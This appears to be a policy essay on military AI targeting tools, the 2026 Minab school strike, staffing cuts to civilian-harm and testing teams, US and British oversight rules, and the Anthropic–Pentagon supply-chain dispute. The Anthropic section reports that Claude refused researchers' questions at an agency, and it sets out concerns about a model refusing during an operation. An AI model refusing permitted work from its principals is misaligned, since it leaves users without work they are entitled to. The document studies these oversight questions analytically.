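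GAO lists four of its eight 2021 recommendations as carried out. One that remains open is to address the causes of lost sleep. In the Navy's fiscal 2022 survey, the two main causes were workload and uncomfortable mattresses. The Navy expects to finish developing better mattresses by September 2028. It also started trials that monitor sailors' sleep and help plan their watches, but couldn't expand them because the trials had no dedicated funding. As of January 2026, it had put an office in charge of fatigue and hoped to have a plan to fund and introduce a system by September 2027.

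### The school in Minab

The United States has published no official finding on the 28 February 2026 strike in Minab, so any account of whether and how staffing contributed to it is provisional. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 150 to nearly 200, and most of the dead were children.

In March, American investigators thought US forces were probably responsible for the strike on an Iranian girls' school but had not reached a conclusion, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside CENTCOM. He said the United States never targets civilians and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In October, Hegseth's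 advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, but by early December there was still no sign of the report.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission said the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and had recklessly failed to check it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, though CENTCOM denies attacking that city on that day. The findings do not establish that AI or a lack of staff caused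 either strike.

Claims about AI and staffing come from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They describe a series of smaller failures:

- The intelligence was out of date. The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although builders had walled the school off from the base by 2017 and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and painted walls.
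- The White House wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to settle the targets. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the list-making that used to take hours.
- Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why they expected this.
- Nobody from the staff who work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut those teams across the Pentagon by about 90%, and CENTCOM's had gone from ten people to one.

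An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, so the people choosing targets couldn't see the record. Hiring more analysts would not have fixed that.

Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People who know its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but they say users of such tools often come to believe the tools do more than the contract requires. If the staff relied on the software to check the age of the intelligence and Palantir relied on the staff, nobody checked it. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such problems, and a person familiar with it told the newspaper that it has already caught some. That suggests software could have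 helped here if anyone had asked for the feature before the war.

The cut to CENTCOM's team could have mattered a great deal. If reviewing each of 1,000 targets had taken half an hour, ten people could have finished in a busy 50-hour week, while one person would have needed 500 hours, or about three months of ordinary working weeks. But commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning, and unless they changed that decision, ten people would have reviewed no more targets than one did. According to the newspaper, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

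None of the officials gives cost as the reason for the cuts. At $150,000 a post, CENTCOM's nine lost posts would save $1.35 million a year, probably less than the price of either Tomahawk missile that hit the school. Cutting 180 posts across the Pentagon would save $27 million, or less than 0.003% of the 2026 defence budget. A government can still cut staff for small savings, but a wish for fewer restraints on the use of force would explain these cuts at least as well. No published evidence shows that Palantir or any other supplier pressed for them.

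### Counting only the failures

Accident reports can show how thin staffing might lead to a death, but not how often it does, because investigators start with a disaster and work backwards. Nobody opens an inquiry when a tired officer steers safely past a tanker, or when the only checker in a targeting cell notices a school on the target list and removes it. Comparing thin staffing with full staffing would require counting these cases too.

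A common condition will turn up in most accidents whether or not it causes them. If the 67% in GAO's survey also applied in 2017, there would have been about a 45% chance (0.67 × 0.67) that the officers on watch on two randomly chosen ships had slept five hours or less. Finding officers with little or no sleep on watch on both the Fitzgerald and the McCain would be less likely, because that is much worse than five hours. The case for fatigue as a cause also rests on separate research on the effects of lost sleep, including Navy data that equate them with the effects of alcohol.

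Hawley reports that two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. That 18% rate matters to an officer deciding whether to let Patriot fire, but it is very uncertain. With so few engagements, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, and the two accidents were hardly independent because the same training lay behind both. A pilot deciding whether to worry about Patriot would care more about the rate per flight. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties in those weeks, so the same two losses amount to less than one in 10,000 flights.

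Investigations also miss many failures. The Tornado's crew were British, the dead sailors were American, and the strike on Minab killed more than a hundred children on the first day of a closely watched war. A strike that kills two farmers in a remote valley may never be investigated, and cuts to the staff who count civilian deaths have made such strikes harder to find. The known cases therefore overstate how often automated systems fail when someone is looking, and they omit failures that nobody looked for.

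GAO collected four years of the Navy's monthly crewing figures for 140 ships, which researchers could use to compare accidents on well-crewed and badly crewed ships. But the Navy had only four significant mishaps at sea in 2017, too few to separate the effect of crew size from luck. Near misses would provide more cases, although overworked crews may be the least likely to report them.

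## Contracts and rules that require human judgement

The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules. A rule can stop a staff cut from going too far only if it covers how many people check a machine's work and how long they have to do it, and the main American and British rules cover neither.

The Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). American officials have described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon. The directive doesn't set a minimum or fixed number of staff, and no single number would suit every weapon.

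Human judgement over the use of force can come before an attack begins, so nobody has to approve each strike. For example, a commander might send a drone to attack rocket launchers in one valley for one hour, with good reason to think that no civilians are there. That decision can count as human judgement even though nobody approves the attack on the launcher the drone finds.

The wording also mainly concerns design. A swarm of ten drones might satisfy it if the operator can cancel any attack. If the unit later gives the same operator 100 drones, the design hasn't changed, but the operator has a tenth of the time for each. The directive has other safeguards, including realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. But a unit can change its staffing after those officials approve the weapon.

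Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so decision-support systems mostly fall outside it. A headquarters that uses Maven could therefore cut the number of people checking targets from four to one without triggering a review under the directive. The law of war still requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target, but it doesn't set a number of checkers either, and one person can feasibly do less than four.

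The Pentagon has a stricter rule for software development. Since September 2026, it has required people to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions that are critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule is easier to follow there than it would be in a targeting cell, because a programmer can usually spend a day on such a change.

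### Revisions in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War until 3 September to complete it. No new version was known by early December, so the 2023 wording still appears to be in force. Trump asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That would protect the commander's authority, but not necessarily the people who check targets for the commander.

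In April, the Pentagon had already changed its doctrine for choosing targets, without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop initiating actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. It justifies the possible use of completely autonomous systems by citing the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI. NDTV's account does not mention cost. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

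A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is stricter than Directive 3000.09, but a statement to a reporter is easier to abandon than a directive, and this one does not define which decisions are critical. Congress might settle the matter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step, though the panel's approval alone does not make the rules law.

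### British policy

British policy is worded differently but has much the same effect. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence paper, the government insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide it by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand, so the drone in the valley could be acceptable in Britain too.

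JSP 936, a ministry directive from 2024, covers AI across defence and makes named senior officers responsible for its ethical risks. It therefore applies to decision-support software, which 3000.09 mostly does not cover, but it does not set the number of checkers a headquarters must employ. The American military also has ethical principles for AI in general, so in both countries a lot depends on whether anyone has to apply the principles when buying a system.

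### A fictional targeting programme

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined this for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. Following real programmes would have taken years and required access to internal documents, so they invented a programme called Targeting AI. It combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person, who decides. For comparison, they invented an ordinary software program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

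They took both through the planning phase, when a programme office writes its strategies for buying, testing, protecting and supporting the software. They checked whether official guidance in five areas was explicit, partial or absent. For Targeting AI, the guidance was explicit only on testing. It was partial on data, cybersecurity, upkeep after delivery and human oversight.

The Pentagon has plenty of guidance on accountability and on people's ability to override a machine. But the pathway does not require a document devoted to human oversight, or a review before development begins at which a programme must show that people can supervise the system. An office could therefore finish its required planning without anyone testing whether the planned staff could catch a wrong target.

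The flight planner needs less protection because its users can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures. An officer who receives a recommended target has no comparable figures to check it against, and must notice when the software is working outside the conditions it can handle.

Only one of the two researchers, who had experience of defence buying, assigned the ratings, so another expert might have rated some areas differently. Offices may also add checks that the written procedure lacks. The study is therefore evidence of a gap in the rules rather than of what happens in practice. Lugo and Davis propose a separate route for AI within the pathway, whose planning documents must cover human oversight.

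### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit what the customer may do with its product, through a term called a *usage restriction*. In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for national security (Wei and Shu, 2026, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*). The Pentagon then sought to use Claude, which was already running inside Maven, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company had to allow any use that the Pentagon deemed lawful.

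The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that had normally applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The formal determination, which he signed on 3 March, let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its contractors' work as well as its own. Hegseth based it on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

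| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stays in force |

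Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the difference between "adversary" and "any person" let the two courts reach opposite results on the same facts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had faced "unlawful retaliation" for its public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). It blocked only punishment that went beyond the disputed contract.

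The appeals court thought the Pentagon's fear of depending on Claude was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

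Wei and Shu give a more general version of the customer's argument. A supplier can build refusals into a model, change it in an update or withdraw the model, while the government remains answerable for the military action. They want a force to be able to replace models easily, and the government to control the rules, the logs and the final approval. They also call "human in the loop" too weak a safeguard unless people can contest and interrupt what the machine proposes. Their argument is conceptual, and they are promoting their own design.

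Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asking on CNBC on 20 November, "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which go well beyond the two uses at the centre of the dispute. His complaint is also hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in the war with Iran, which continued after the talks had collapsed.

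Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. In court, the company also objected that the Pentagon had not given it the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. The appeals court agreed but called the error harmless.

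Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in October. They argued that Hegseth had found his reasons after making his decision, and that AI companies would stop setting safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked. A refusal during an operation would be dangerous, but the Pentagon could avoid that by buying a different model. The Pentagon's case for the designation is stronger where a contractor has built Claude into something the military can't easily replace.

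On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, but there was no sign of a decision by early December.

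### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks failed, and accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes. It said its contract also barred using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The press reported at the time that xAI had also accepted all lawful uses.

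OpenAI's limit resembles Anthropic's, but it is based partly on the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon revised the directive to require less human control, a contract tied to whatever policy is in force would permit more autonomy. A contract can instead use the policy as it stood at signing, so the protection depends on the exact wording. OpenAI could reply that an elected government should decide how much human control to require, and that the company keeps some influence by staying involved.

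Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). It also requires contracts to bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026).

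In this dispute, the customer pressed for fewer limits and a supplier resisted. Their published reasons concerned control, reliability and civil liberties, not staff costs.

Even if Anthropic had got everything it asked for, a targeting cell could have used Claude with only one person checking its output, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons requires only that a person give final approval.

### When a supplier can be sued

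Defence contractors' partial immunity from lawsuits gives them less reason to care how many people check their software's output. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer after his son survived a crash into the sea but drowned. He argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court recognised a defence for military contractors accused of a design defect. It applies if:

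- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them; and
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that the government should be free to choose the designs of its equipment. If contractors had to pay for those choices, they would raise their prices and the government would end up paying.

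A firm that sells the military the same software it sells to other customers may struggle to defend itself in a lawsuit by showing that the government approved precise specifications. That defence would be stronger if the government had specified one operator for 20 drones and the lawsuit claimed that one was too few. Frequent updates weaken the defence, because the version that failed may no longer match what the government approved.

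The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about. A company that has never tested its product with only one checker may have nothing to report, so the legal defence gives it little reason to run that test.

When the defence succeeds, the government does not normally pay instead. Service members generally can't sue the United States for injuries that arise from their service, and the government has kept its immunity for combat and for injuries in foreign countries. The victim often bears the loss, so the harm is missing from the buyer's budget. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued both the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both.

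*Boyle* protects a supplier from lawsuits by injured people and their families. The Pentagon can still withhold payment or cancel a contract if the product fails to meet the contract's terms, so it could use those terms to keep the human checks in place.

### A minimum number of checkers

Suppose a rule required every targeting cell to have two people on duty who only check targets. Keeping one extra person on duty around the clock takes about five people working 1,800 hours a year each. At $150,000 a person, a cell that would otherwise have one checker would cost about $750,000 more a year.

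The main objection is that the rule sets a minimum number of checkers but not how much attention they must give each target. At 80 targets an hour, two checkers can give each target 90 seconds of one person's time. If the commander asks for 400, that falls to 18 seconds, and the cell still complies. The Navy's experience also suggests that officials short of money may lower the minimum to match the posts they can afford. If the software improves greatly, the force may keep paying for checkers it doesn't need.

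### A minimum time for each target

A minimum of two minutes per target would tie the number of checkers to the amount of work. At 80 targets an hour, the cell would need three checkers on duty, instead of the one it needs at 45 seconds per target. Staffing the two extra positions around the clock would cost about $1.5 million a year. A commander who wanted more targets would have to find more people or wait.

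The main objection is that checking causes delay. More checkers prevent a queue, but each target still takes 75 seconds longer, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute in all. Hegseth has already told commanders to treat delay as a danger in itself when they defend against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A rule could exempt self-defence and targets that are about to move, though commanders under time pressure might then label every target urgent.

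Software could enforce the rule cheaply by recording how long a checker had the file open, but the rule would be easy to evade. An officer could open the file and look at something else for two minutes, or spend the time rereading the software's summary.

### A measured error rate

A contract could pay the full fee only if fewer than 0.5% of the software's nominations are wrong. If analysts independently check a random sample of 600 nominations and find no errors, the force can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. If each check takes an hour, the test costs about $50,000 in pay, or $200,000 a year if the software is updated every 90 days and the force repeats the test after each update.

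However, software with a true error rate of 0.25%, half the contract's limit, would fail that test 78% of the time. It would usually pass a test that used a sample of about 4,000 and allowed a suitable number of errors, but running four of these larger tests a year would cost about $1.3 million. A supplier would have good reason to insist on the larger test, and a buyer would have good reason to prefer the smaller one.

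The main objection is that measuring an error rate requires somebody to know the right answer. Analysts may be able to confirm what stood in an open field, but not what was inside a building that a strike has since destroyed. If they leave such cases out, the measured rate describes only the easy targets. The contract would also need a limit on missed targets, because software can avoid mistakes by nominating almost no targets.

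The figure would also describe only the software, so a force could meet it and still employ too few people to catch the remaining errors. Federal guidance on buying AI already supports continuing tests with data that the agency controls, as Lugo and Davis note, so the idea is not unusual.

### Tests with the planned crew

An outside team could instead run the planted-error trial suggested for Scarlet Dragon, with crews of the size the force intends to employ working a full 12-hour shift. At 80 targets an hour, the trial needs 960 nominations. If each takes two hours to prepare, and ten crews of two work through the same set, the staff time costs about $180,000, slightly more than one checker's annual pay.

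The main objection is that the result goes out of date if the supplier updates the software or the force cuts the crew a month after the test. Repeating the test takes time, and Hegseth's memorandum shows that the Pentagon has little patience for delay. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

A force could treat a smaller crew as a material change. An official who wanted to go from two checkers to one would first have to show that one checker could still catch the errors. This seems the most useful of these conditions, because it would stop only the cuts that did harm. It would also fit the existing procedure fairly easily, since Lugo and Davis found that testing was the one area with explicit guidance. The programme's test strategy would have to state the crew size, and approval of the strategy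 would lapse if the crew shrank.

People would still have to run the tests. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to 46 staff, about half its previous size. He expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year.
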